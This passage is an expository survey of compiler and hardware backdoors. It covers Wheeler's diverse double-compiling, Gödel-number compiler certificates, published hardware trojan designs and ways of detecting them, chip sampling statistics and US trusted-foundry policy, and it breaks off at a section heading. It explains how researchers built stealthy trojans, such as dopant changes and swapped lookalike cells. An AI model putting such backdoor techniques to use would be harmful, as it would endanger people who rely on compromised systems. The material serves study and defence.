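Most programs come from compilers that nobody has proved correct, including GCC. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to check such a compiler by rebuilding it through a second one and comparing the results, a method he called diverse double-compiling (DDC). He worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organization, and had published a simpler version at a security conference in 2005. DDC can show that a compiler's binary does what its source code specifies. People can then find a backdoor by reading the source code, which they could not do with a compiler like Thompson's.

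Programmers had suggested parts of this before. In 1984 Draper proposed recompiling a suspect compiler with a different one to remove any backdoor, but that alone means trusting the second compiler instead. Henry Spencer later posted a few sentences describing the idea that became DDC. Nobody had publicly tried it. When the subject came up on GCC's mailing list in 2004, one person wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it."

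### Compiling twice

The person doing the check needs the suspect binary, its source code, a second compiler, and the source code of the suspect's parent, which is the compiler that built it. The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. It can also have exactly the same source code, as in the GCC and Rust builds. The check has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source code with the second compiler. The result is stage 1.
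2. Use stage 1 to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result is stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

If c(s, k) stands for the binary that compiler k makes from source s, then stage 2 is c(suspect source, c(parent source, second compiler)).

As a rehearsal, Wheeler recommends repeating the original build with the original compiler to see whether it reproduces the suspect binary. Thompson's compiler would pass, so the rehearsal shows only whether the checker knows every setting that affected the original build.

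Stage 2 can match even though two compilers almost never turn the same source code into the same binary. Stage 1 will look nothing like the original parent, because the second compiler produced it, but both are translations of the same source code and should behave the same way. For example, if two C compilers translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, the two binaries will differ but both will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is a binary, so stage 1 and the original parent should produce the same binary when they compile the same source.

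Suppose a machine has two codes for every operation, one even and one odd, which do the same thing. Codes 10 and 11 read a program, 20 and 21 translate it, and 30 and 31 write the result. The suspect compiler's source code lists these three operations and contains the rule "always use even codes". The compiler is its own parent, so an honest binary is 10 20 30. The second compiler uses odd codes, so stage 1 is 11 21 31. When stage 1 compiles the source code, it follows the even-code rule and writes 10 20 30.

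An attacker could add an operation, 90 or 91, that recognizes the compiler's source code and adds itself to the output. With 90, the infected binary is 10 20 30 90, and it makes an exact copy of itself from the clean source code. The second compiler has no such operation, so stage 2 is still 10 20 30 and the comparison fails. The table also shows what happens when the second compiler has its own backdoor.

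| Suspect binary | Second compiler | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 20 30 | Clean | 11 21 31 | 10 20 30 | Yes |
| 10 20 30 90 | Clean | 11 21 31 | 10 20 30 | No |
| 10 20 30 90 | Backdoor that ignores this source code | 11 21 31 | 10 20 30 | No |
| 10 20 30 90 | Backdoor that adds a different operation, 40 or 41 | 11 21 31 41 | 10 20 30 40 | No |
| 10 20 30 90 | Backdoor that adds the same operation | 11 21 31 91 | 10 20 30 90 | Yes |

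The infection escapes only if the second compiler makes the same malicious change to the same source code.

Comparing bits is easy, and it also avoids having to decide whether two different binaries always behave alike, which no procedure can do for every pair. If such a procedure existed, someone could write two programs that each run it on the pair, behave differently if it returns "alike", and behave identically if it returns "different". The procedure would be wrong either way.

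### What the proof assumes

Wheeler stated his assumptions in formal logic and used an automatic theorem prover, Prover9, to find three proofs. A separate program, Ivy, checked them.

The main theorem is that if stage 2 is identical to the suspect binary, then the suspect binary does exactly what its source code specifies. The proof assumes that the second compiler translates the parent's source code accurately, and that the parent's source code describes a compiler that would translate the suspect's source code accurately. The first assumption implies that stage 1 does what the parent's source code specifies. Given the second, stage 1 translates the suspect's source code accurately, so stage 2 does what that code specifies. If the suspect binary has the same bytes as stage 2, it does too.

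The theorem also assumes that someone carried out the steps as described on the right files. The computers, the comparison program and the means of copying the suspect binary must not interfere. For example, an infected operating system could run one file but supply a clean one when someone tried to copy it. Wheeler's remedy is to shut that system down and read the file directly from its disk.

This theorem would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed the comparison, so Wheeler also proved that they pass under certain conditions. The parent's binary must match the parent's source code, and the parent must have built the suspect from the suspect's source code. The parent must also give the same output every time it compiles that source, which some compilers don't do because they use random numbers or put the time of compilation into their output. This requirement doesn't apply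 to the second compiler. The third proof covers the common case in which an older compiler built the parent, and shows that the parent's binary matches its source if the older compiler translated that source accurately.

If the assumptions of the main theorem hold, a match establishes that the binary is faithful to its source. A mismatch is much less informative because it shows only that at least one condition failed, and the cause could be a backdoor or a forgotten setting.

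Somebody still has to read the source code, including the parent compiler's. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code in version 2 of a compiler's source and removes it from version 3. Version 2 then builds an infected version 3 from clean source code. If the person doing the check uses version 2's source as the parent, stage 2 will also be infected and will match the infected version 3. The method also cannot detect unwelcome behaviour that the source code openly specifies. In 2016 programmers discovered that an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls that collect usage data to the programs it compiled. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives this as an example of something the check would not typically detect.

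### How good the second compiler must be

The second compiler has to compile only one program correctly, the parent. It can be slow, lack most features of the language, and produce code for a different type of processor. It can even contain many bugs and backdoors, as long as none of them affects this compilation. A verified compiler such as CompCert would suit the job well. It may lack optimizations that people want in everyday use, but they could use it once to check a faster, unverified compiler.

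Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted", meaning there is good reason to think it has no backdoor that would affect the check. This is closer to what Gollmann called trustworthy. For example, if a different team wrote the compiler, an attacker would have had to reach both teams. If it comes from an original disc made years before anyone wrote the suspect compiler, it is unlikely to contain code that recognizes the suspect. The person doing the check can also rename variables and reorder statements in the parent's source code without changing its meaning, which would probably keep a backdoor like Thompson's from triggering.

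In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Wheeler answers that this result concerns accidental mistakes, and that nobody would accidentally write a backdoor that copies itself, or put the same one in two compilers. That is a good answer about accidents, but one attacker could still have corrupted both compilers on purpose. For example, if programmers used the suspect compiler to build an early version of the second one, the suspect could have infected it. Wheeler therefore prefers a second compiler that no version of the suspect has ever compiled.

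To avoid detection, an attacker has to guess which compilers people might use for the check and put the same malicious change in all of them. The person doing the check can choose a compiler after the attack, use several in turn, or write a private one. If agent B sends agent A the source code and binary of B's compiler, A can check that they match using a compiler B doesn't know about, so A doesn't need to rely on B's honesty about the binary.

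If the second compiler were used for everything, which might seem simpler, an attacker would need to corrupt only that one, and there would be nothing to compare it with.

### Trying it on real compilers

For the 2005 paper, Wheeler tested the Tiny C Compiler, a small compiler that Fabrice Bellard had developed from a programming contest entry. He built an up-to-date binary through a chain of three versions and then tried to reproduce it with GCC as the second compiler. At first the results did not match. After much effort he found two causes, neither malicious.

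Tiny C had a bug in how it converted certain numbers, which made it miscompile a line of its own source code. The resulting binary still worked, but it sometimes generated six-byte instructions instead of three-byte ones. GCC compiled the line correctly, so stage 1 generated the short instructions. The other cause of the mismatch was that Tiny C stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, leaving old data in the other two. After he worked around both problems, the files were identical. He later found the number bug in a list of known faults that came with Tiny C.

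GCC had also built the first Tiny C compiler in the chain, so a backdoor in GCC could have entered both sides of the comparison. The test showed that the procedure works and detects very small differences, but it gave little evidence that Tiny C was free of backdoors.

Wheeler's doctoral committee asked him to try the method on a malicious compiler. He used two compilers that Wolfgang Goerigk had written for the language Lisp, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both produced the same code for a program that calculates factorials, and both could reproduce themselves from the correct source code. They differed on a program called login, which returned "This is the correct login" when compiled with the correct compiler and "This is the incorrect login" when compiled with the corrupted one.

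With an existing Lisp system as the second compiler, stage 2 was identical to the correct compiler's binary and different from the corrupted one's. The differences also showed what the corrupted compiler was doing, because the roughly 270 extra lines included the text of the login program and copies of the compiler's own source code. These compilers were only a few dozen lines long in their correct form, so the malicious part was easy to see. In a large compiler, a mismatch would take much more work to interpret.

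The third test was on GCC, to see whether the method would work on a large, widely used compiler. Wheeler and his colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to reproduce the GCC binaries that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. They failed, even with help from an engineer at Red Hat, because the distributors had not recorded everything that went into the builds. Wheeler then built a binary of GCC 3.0.4 himself and tried to reproduce it using Intel's C compiler. He chose this older version of GCC partly because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer ones.

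The build wrote the name of the working directory into the binary, so both builds had to use the same directory name. It also used a form of a standard command that newer systems no longer accepted. The problem that took longest to solve involved a library called libiberty. GCC's documentation stated that each stage of the build recompiled everything, but the build copied this library from one stage to the next, so part of the finished compiler still came from whichever compiler had started the process. Wheeler changed the build to recompile the library, and all seven files then matched bit for bit, including the main compiler file of more than six million bytes.

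This result is good evidence that the method can handle an industrial compiler, but not about the GCC binaries that people were using in 2009, because he tested one he had built for the purpose. The test also left out the separate programs that GCC relies on, such as the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine instructions. An infected assembler used on both sides could have made the same change to both results. A check on the compiler would also miss the 2026 attack through strip, because strip alters programs after the compiler has finished with them.

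### Evron's objection

Wheeler announced the dissertation on a mailing list for programmers interested in security. Evron (2009) joined the discussion that followed with a message titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, in which he praised the work but objected that the problem is not limited to compilers. He argued that the chain of trust can continue up and down from the compiler indefinitely, until people take something on blind faith.

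In a reply that Evron quoted, Wheeler said that the word "compiler" can cover as much of the system as the person doing the check wants, including the whole operating system. That person then needs all the source code for those parts, a second compiler that can handle it, and enough time. If the results match, all those binaries correspond to their source code. Wheeler also disputed the word "blind". He agreed that people must eventually accept some components, but said that in this case they have also checked the original ones against a separate system. Evron answered that the process is still endless, because one has to trust the second system not to contain a backdoor.

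The first part of the reply works for anything that has source code and a build that gives the same result every time. It would have covered the assembler that the GCC test left out. In 2009 it was still only a proposal, and the dissertation lists recompiling an entire operating system as future work. It excludes software whose makers keep the source code secret, unless they run the check themselves or let someone else run it.

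Wheeler thought the method could in theory extend to processors, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Real chips have small defects, so a sensitive test would pick up differences that do not matter. Contracts often prevent designers from seeing exactly what the factory puts on their chips. A successful comparison would also apply only to the chip that was tested, whereas a result for a file applies to every identical copy.

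Evron was right that the second system remains an assumption. Wheeler acknowledges that one could check the second compiler with another, and that one with yet another, until reaching a compiler that people accept for other reasons or a loop of compilers that check each other. These are two of the outcomes in Agrippa's trilemma. But Wheeler was right that the assumption is not blind. The check replaces the assumption that one particular binary is clean with the smaller assumption that the second system doesn't contain a matching attack. The user can gather evidence about this by looking into who built the two systems and with what tools.

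### Certifying each compilation with a number

In *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira (2025) object that DDC fails if both compilers are compromised, and they propose a check that needs no second compiler. They calculate one number from the source code and another from the compiled program, and the two must be equal. The encoding comes from Kurt Gödel, who used it in 1931 to prove his incompleteness theorems.

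The encoding gives each kind of symbol a number and each position a prime, in the order 2, 3, 5 and so on. It raises each prime to the power of the number for the symbol in that position, then multiplies the results. If a is 4, the plus sign is 3 and b is 7, then a + b becomes 2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷, which is 33,750,000, and b + a becomes 2⁷ × 3³ × 5⁴, which is 2,160,000. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, so adding, removing or reordering symbols changes the number.

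In a program, the symbols are constructs such as a return statement, and the corresponding group of compiled instructions receives the same number. In the paper's scheme, a return statement and the pair of instructions that carries it out both have the exponent 19. A backdoor in the compiled program would add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source, so the totals would differ. The numbers quickly become enormous, but a computer can store them as a list of primes and powers, which grows only in proportion to the program.

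The certificate depends on the programs that calculate the two numbers. An infected compiler could make one of those programs skip a backdoor's instructions. The rules are short, so several people could write their own calculators and compare the answers, but users would then be relying on the calculators being independent, much as they rely on independence with DDC. They would also rely on the processor and on the tables that match instructions to constructs. The compiled form in the paper is a simplified version of the instructions for RISC-V, a real type of processor. It allows unlimited registers, the small storage slots in a processor. A real processor has a fixed number, so a further step has to fit the program to the machine, and that step must also be correct.

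De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira built a compiler called Charon to demonstrate the idea. It handles a subset of C large enough for FaCT, a small language for writing cryptographic software. The subset excludes functions that call themselves and arithmetic on memory addresses, both of which compilers written in C normally use. The certificate also requires the compiled program to keep the source code's statements in their original order, but compilers like GCC routinely merge, move and delete instructions to make programs faster. Charon therefore cannot yet certify a compiler like the one Thompson infected.

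## Malicious circuits in chips and the search for them, 2005 to 2026

A verified kernel, or a compiler checked against a second one, still runs on a chip, and a malicious circuit in that chip could defeat those checks. In February 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, warned that attackers had an "enormous and increasing" opportunity to plant one. By then the department could realistically get high-performance chips only from commercial suppliers, which were moving design, manufacturing and testing to many countries. King, Tucek and colleagues cited the warning in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008) and built a processor to show what an attacker could do.

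### From design to silicon

*T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides the making of a chip into five phases. Engineers describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, and software turns the description into a netlist. Another program places the gates, routes the wires, and writes a geometric blueprint of the chip. The foundry makes the chip from the blueprint. Finally, someone packages the chip so that it can go on a circuit board.

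The finished chip has a layer of transistors at the bottom and several layers of wiring above, joined by small vertical connectors called vias. Designers usually choose from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks that each do a small job, such as inverting a signal. They rarely draw transistors one by one.

An attacker can tamper with a chip at almost any stage. An employee of the design firm could add a circuit, as could a company that sold the firm part of the design. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, point out that design software runs to millions of lines, so a few extra lines that add a trojan could easily go unnoticed. Someone could also alter the blueprint on its way to the foundry or once it arrives, or swap the finished chips for copies during shipping. Changes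 made at the foundry are especially hard to check for, because the design firm gets back a sealed piece of silicon.

Most trojans that researchers have designed have two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger detects a particular condition, such as an unusual series of bytes, and the payload then does the damage. In Thompson's login backdoor, the password "codenih" was the trigger and access to the account was the payload. A good trigger almost never goes off by accident, so testers don't find it, but the attacker can set it off at will.

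An attacker at the foundry sees only the shapes in the blueprint and must add the trojan to them. According to Trippel and colleagues, the attacker has to find empty space for the extra parts, run a wire from them to a wire that matters, and connect the parts to each other. Some space is usually available because designers fill only 60% to 80% of the transistor layer to leave room for the wiring.

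### A login backdoor in a processor

King and colleagues made two malicious versions of Leon3, a processor whose design is public. They ran both on an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture, so no foundry was involved.

The first version has 959 extra gates that detect a secret series of bytes in the data passing through the processor. Once those bytes appear, the processor stops checking whether a program may use a piece of memory. An attacker who can run a program on the machine, even with the fewest privileges, can then change the operating system's records and become administrator.

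The other version has a hidden mode of operation, which needed 1,341 extra gates in a processor of about 1.8 million, an increase of 0.08%. The attacker sends the computer an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to read the packet to decide whether to discard it, and as it does, the processor detects secret bytes in the packet and loads the rest as a hidden program. The operating system then discards the packet. The hidden program waits for someone to log in with the password "letmein", makes the password check succeed, and removes itself.

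The backdoor was hard to notice from the slowdown alone. When an attacker used it to log in and steal a file, other programs on the machine ran 1.34% slower on average, compared with 1.32% when the attacker used the real password. Leaving the hidden mode on permanently was easier to notice, because it slowed them by 13%.

No inspection of the software would find this backdoor, and the proof about seL4 would not apply to such a processor.

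Testing the chip is also unlikely to find it. Tests work well for manufacturing defects, which are not designed to escape detection, but a tester would have to happen on a long secret series of bytes to set off a malicious circuit. King and colleagues calculated that even a modest processor, with sixteen registers and 80 kilobytes of fast internal memory, has at least 2^655,872 possible states, far too many to test.

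Another approach is to compare a chip's power use or radio emissions with those of a "golden" chip that is known to be clean. Dubrova and colleagues put the smallest trojan this method can detect at between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. The login backdoor was about one part in 1,300, so it might be detectable, though King and colleagues noted that an attacker could build the small added circuit in a style that draws constant power. The method also needs a clean chip, and the person doing the check has no obvious way to get one if every chip comes from the suspect factory.

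### Changing transistors without adding any

Later trojans were much smaller. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) altered the dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts, and added nothing to the circuit. There are two types of dopant, P and N, and a transistor works only if each is in the right place.

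Their simplest example is an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. It has two transistors. One connects the output to the supply voltage, which stands for 1, and the other to ground, which stands for 0. Becker and colleagues swapped the dopant type in the first transistor, which permanently connected the output to the supply, and changed the dopant at one end of the second, which cut the output off from ground. The inverter then always outputs 1, but its wiring and the outlines of its parts look the same as before.

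They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make secret keys, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can find the keys. The last stage of the generator stores two random 128-bit values, K and c, and encrypts c with K to produce its output. Normally, an attacker has one chance in 2^128 of guessing an output.

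The trojan fixes all 128 bits of K, and all but n bits of c, at values the attacker knows. The output then depends on only n random bits, so the chance of guessing it is one in 2^n. The attacker chooses n. With n = 32 there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. The output still passes the standard randomness tests, because the encryption scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random even when only a few input bits change.

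The generator also tests itself whenever the computer starts. It disconnects the source of randomness, feeds in a fixed series of test values, and compresses the results into a 32-bit checksum, which it compares with a stored one. Fixing 224 of the 256 bits would normally change the checksum. But the attacker knows the test values and can simulate different choices for the fixed bits until one gives the right checksum. Dubrova and colleagues estimated that this would take about two billion (2^31) attempts on average, which is feasible.

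They proposed making the test values depend on a key that the user, or a company the user trusts, programs into the chip after it leaves the factory. The attacker would then have to choose the fixed bits without knowing the test. Wheeler let people choose the second compiler after an attack for a similar reason. The keyed test protects against a foundry that tampers with the generator, provided the foundry does not also tamper with the test circuit.

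Becker and colleagues showed that a dopant change can also leak a secret without changing any result. They altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that, for two of the eight possible inputs, a gate used about 80% more energy than normal. Someone measuring the circuit's power use could then work out the key. The researchers thought the hardest part of the attack in practice would be reverse-engineering the design and learning how the manufacturer tests it.

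*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal dopant changes, which earlier researchers had assumed ordinary inspection could not detect. The microscope fires electrons at a surface and measures how many come out. At some settings more come out than go in, so the surface becomes positively charged, pulls some electrons back and looks darker. A metal contact that touches a large conducting region can draw in replacement electrons, so it stays bright. The dopants under the contact determine the size of that region and therefore affect how bright the contact looks.

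Sugawara and colleagues tested this on a chip whose designers had used dopants in the same way to hide a circuit from competitors. They could tell apart all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon, which they could hardly do with an optical microscope. But they had to photograph the contact layer, which lies between the transistors and the wiring, at up to four times the usual magnification, taking up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring needs. So an inspector can find dopant trojans, but only by looking for them specifically and paying much more.

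### A capacitor as a trigger

Yang, Hicks and colleagues pointed out in *A2* (2016) that an attacker usually has to choose between a small trojan and one that stays hidden during testing. The extra logic that hides a trojan from testing makes it large enough for inspection or power measurements to catch. Without that logic, the trojan is small but always on, so testing catches it.

Their trojan, A2, avoids the choice by using a capacitor as the trigger. The capacitor stores electric charge, taking a little from a nearby wire each time the wire switches between 0 and 1. When it is full, it forces one stored bit to a value the attacker wants, in this case the bit that records whether the current program has full control of the processor. An attacker can gain full control by running an ordinary program that switches the wire in the right way, but normal use and testing are very unlikely to switch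 it that way. According to Trippel and colleagues, A2 adds only two cells to the chip, the capacitor and one logic gate.

Trippel and colleagues designed a defence that stops the foundry from connecting such a trojan. A2 needs to reach an important wire, so their software surrounds important wires with guard wires on every side, which an attacker would have to cut or move. After manufacture, the designer sends an electrical pulse down each guard wire and times the echoes, which change if anyone has altered the wire. The guard wires add about 1% overhead. The defence stopped A2 in an evaluation with a tool that looks for places where a trojan would fit. However, the designer has to know which wires are important, and the method only covers trojans that add something to the chip, which excludes dopant changes because they need no new wire.

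### Comparing chips with their blueprints

In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether people could find small changes to a chip by comparing photographs of it with its blueprint. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they used four chips that Thorben Moos, one of the group, had designed for his doctoral research and sent to be manufactured. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where a smaller number means smaller features.

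The team could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos changed the blueprints instead. This created the same kind of mismatch between chip and blueprint as altering the chip would have. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each standard cell with the blueprint.

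They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three they missed were on the 28 nanometre chip, the smallest of the four generations, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million, which is few enough for people to check by hand.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a new method that reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, which show up as bright dots. To make a clean pattern for each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples from the chip and kept the dots that appeared in most of them. Their software flags a cell if another type's pattern fits it clearly better than the pattern of the type named in the blueprint.

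The table compares the two methods on the 24 of Moos's changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip.

| Chip | Found by Puschner's team | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

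The new method found the three replacements that the earlier one had missed. It raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres, because the software mistook bright blotches in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together. They also worked with published data whose answers were available, while Puschner's team had searched blind.

A careful attacker, though, would choose different replacements from Moos's. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but did different jobs, and scored each pair by the share of vias that lined up. Most pairs scored low, but the 28 nanometre library had five pairs with a perfect score of 1, and the 90 and 40 nanometre libraries had one each. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97.

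Most of these lookalikes are opposites. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter reverses it. Swapping a cell for its opposite changes what the circuit does but leaves the vias in place, so the wires already lead to the right places.

To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues altered blueprints for Ibex, a processor core with a public design. Two swaps of an inverter and a buffer at 28 nanometres, or three swaps of XOR and XNOR at 65 nanometres, made the check on a program's privileges always succeed. Any program could then read keys and passwords from protected memory. They tested this in simulation but did not manufacture the chip. Their trojan has no trigger, so people would notice it as soon as an ordinary program did something the processor should have refused.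 Adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

Sharper images would help with noise but would not separate cells whose vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues found that the average similarity between cells was about 0.36 in the three larger generations and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. They expect it to rise further in newer generations, but this prediction rests on a single 28 nanometre library. Their claim that two cells are indistinguishable applies only to this kind of image. Imaging that shows dopants could separate some pairs, but they expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

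As a remedy, they told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical-looking pairs at 28 nanometres. The resulting chip was 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power. The foundry could still insert one of these cells, but it would have to replace a cell that looks different, and an inspector could see the change.

This inspection works against a limited attacker. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the blueprint leaving the design firm is trustworthy and that the attacker can only replace one standard cell with another from the same library. One person with access to the files could do that without the rest of the foundry noticing. They do not consider an attacker who changes dopants or the manufacturing process, and they write that no practical defence exists against an attacker with almost no restrictions. A clean result therefore means only that nobody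 made a change the inspection can detect.

### Why one clean chip does not clear the next

This kind of inspection destroys the chip. X-rays can produce detailed images without destroying it, but the method needs a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging does not show enough detail. So a buyer can inspect only a sample of the chips and has to use the rest uninspected.

Chips of the same model, unlike copies of a file, can differ, because a foundry can alter only some of them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a foundry that makes smart cards for a bank. The foundry could use a second set of masks, the stencils that put the circuit on the silicon, for only a few cards in each batch. The money stolen through those cards could exceed the cost of the extra masks.

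Suppose a foundry alters a fraction f of the chips in a large batch, and the buyer picks n chips at random and destroys them for inspection. Each has a 1 − f chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean and the buyer misses the trojan is (1 − f)^n. The table shows this chance for n = 10, and the number of chips the buyer would have to destroy for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

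| Share of chips altered | Chance of missing with 10 inspected | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

When the fraction f is small, the buyer needs to inspect about 3/f chips. King and colleagues cited figures of up to $250,000 and up to a week to reverse-engineer one chip. At $250,000 each, inspecting 299 chips would cost about $75 million. Newer methods are probably cheaper. Dorschel and colleagues estimated that analysing their 28 nanometre chip took less than 30 hours, mostly computing time on a laptop, not counting the time to prepare and photograph the chip.

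Sampling therefore works well against a foundry that alters every chip, since inspecting one chip is enough if the change is visible, but poorly against a foundry that alters only a few. If one chip in 100,000 is altered, a buyer who destroys 1,000 to inspect them still has a 99% chance of missing it.

The formula also makes assumptions that favour the buyer. One is that an inspector always recognizes an altered chip. If the trojan consists of swapped lookalikes, the inspector will miss it every time, and destroying more chips will not help. Another is that the sample is random, but a foundry or distributor that knows which customer a chip is for can send altered chips to its target and clean ones to everyone else.

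This matters when agent A is trying to assess the particular processor in agent B's computer. That processor still works, so nobody can have taken it apart. A has to infer its condition from other chips, and that inference depends on the assumption that the factory treated them all alike.

Nondestructive methods could in principle test every chip. Ashok and colleagues measured the magnetic fields above working FPGAs and used machine learning to sort the results. They detected trojans whose triggers took up at least 0.5% of the logic, several times the share that King's login backdoor added.

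### Backdoors in chips that people bought

All these trojans came from researchers. Becker and colleagues counted 15 papers from 2007 and 199 from 2012 that mentioned hardware trojans or malicious hardware. They said in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real trojan, and repeated this in 2014. Dubrova and colleagues mentioned claims of malicious circuits in some personal computers and predictable random number generators in some processors, but said that nobody had confirmed either.

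In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip with military customers. They had extracted a secret key that gave access to functions the chip's users could not control. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security, and other engineers thought the access was probably left over from factory testing. The dispute was mostly about the purpose of the access, and it produced no evidence that a foundry had altered the design.

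A better-documented case is the FM11RF08S, a contactless card chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020 as an unlicensed alternative to NXP's widely used MIFARE Classic. The chip had new protection against the known attacks on such cards. Teuwen reported in *MIFARE Classic* (2024) that it also had a hardware backdoor.

Teuwen, who works at the security company Quarkslab, first devised a way to recover a card's keys within minutes if the same key protected at least three sections of a card or three cards. He then discovered that the chip also accepted a key that the card's owner had not set, which SecurityWeek reported he found using this attack. Anyone who knows this key and has a few minutes with a card can recover all the keys its owner chose. Security Affairs reported that older cards from several manufacturers shared a different backdoor key.

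This is a real backdoor in a chip that people used, but it differs from the attack the Defense Science Board feared. Because one key works across a whole model, the backdoor was presumably part of the design rather than added by a foundry to a few chips. Comparing the card with its blueprint would not have revealed the backdoor, because the blueprint would contain it too. Buyers could have found it by reading the design, but they did not have the design.

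There seems to be no public case in which a foundry secretly added a trojan to another company's chip. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because few buyers take chips apart and a trojan with a good trigger would give them no reason to. Attackers may also have had easier methods. King and colleagues listed several cases of tampering with equipment before it reached its users, none of which involved a malicious circuit in a chip. The cases included typewriters for the US embassy in Moscow that Russian agents modified to copy documents, and external hard drives sold in Taiwan with software that sent out personal data.

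## Choosing or dividing the chip factory, 2004 to 2026

A buyer who cannot inspect every chip can choose who makes them. In 2003 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Paul Wolfowitz, called for a strategy to secure trusted sources of chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). An archived page of the Defense Acquisition University, *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program*, dates the resulting guidance to January 2004. Under that guidance, work began on a rule that the most critical military systems could use custom chips only from trusted foundries. The Department of Defense and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004.

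### What an accredited supplier has shown

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency in California, accredits the suppliers. Accreditation is open to foundries and to firms that make masks or that design, package, test, or broker chips. According to slides by Chesebrough (2024), a supplier needs cleared premises and staff, quality controls, internal and external audits, and a chain of custody, a record of who held the chips at each stage. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year.

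DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* bases trust on "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" that produce a chip. Accreditation is therefore evidence about the people and premises, not about any particular chip. It makes some of the attacks in the last section harder. A foundry worker would need a security clearance and would have to get past the audits to swap a set of masks, and anyone swapping finished chips in transit would have to falsify the custody record. But a spy who already had a clearance could make both swaps. The buyer relies on people's good intentions, and the evidence for those is background checks and the threat of prosecution.

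The rule covers only chips that a company designs, makes or adapts for a specific military use. A weapon can also contain ordinary commercial processors, and the rule does not require those to come from an accredited plant.

### Dependence on IBM

Only one US-based company, IBM, could make advanced chips to the programme's requirements. The NSA managed a contract with IBM alone, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. From 2006 the department also accredited suppliers of older technology, and by August 2014 there were 64, including IBM. Fifteen of the others could manufacture chips, but none could match IBM's most advanced processes, and defence contractors made little use of these suppliers.

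In October 2014 IBM announced that it would hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States, and the transfer was complete by July 2015. GAO found no near-term alternative to the plants. The Defense Department's strategy had covered malicious changes and leaks of secret designs, but not the risk of losing its only advanced supplier. The Potomac Institute warned that the department had no plan for the loss, although its agreement with IBM, renewable each year, could have run until 2023.

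The sale did not change any chip that IBM had already delivered, and most of the staff could keep working in the same buildings. But the department had relied on the owner as well as the staff, and it could not stop the owner from selling. An assumption about a company's intentions has to hold for as long as the buyer needs new chips, and military systems often stay in service for decades.

GlobalFoundries remained the main supplier. The Department of Defense later gave it a $3.13 billion contract under which the government can place orders for ten years, and GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* lists accredited plants in New York and Vermont. But in 2018 the company stopped developing a 7 nanometre process. A working group quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* had already warned that the lack of accredited foundries for advanced chips could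 put the department at a disadvantage.

### From vetted factories to measured assurance

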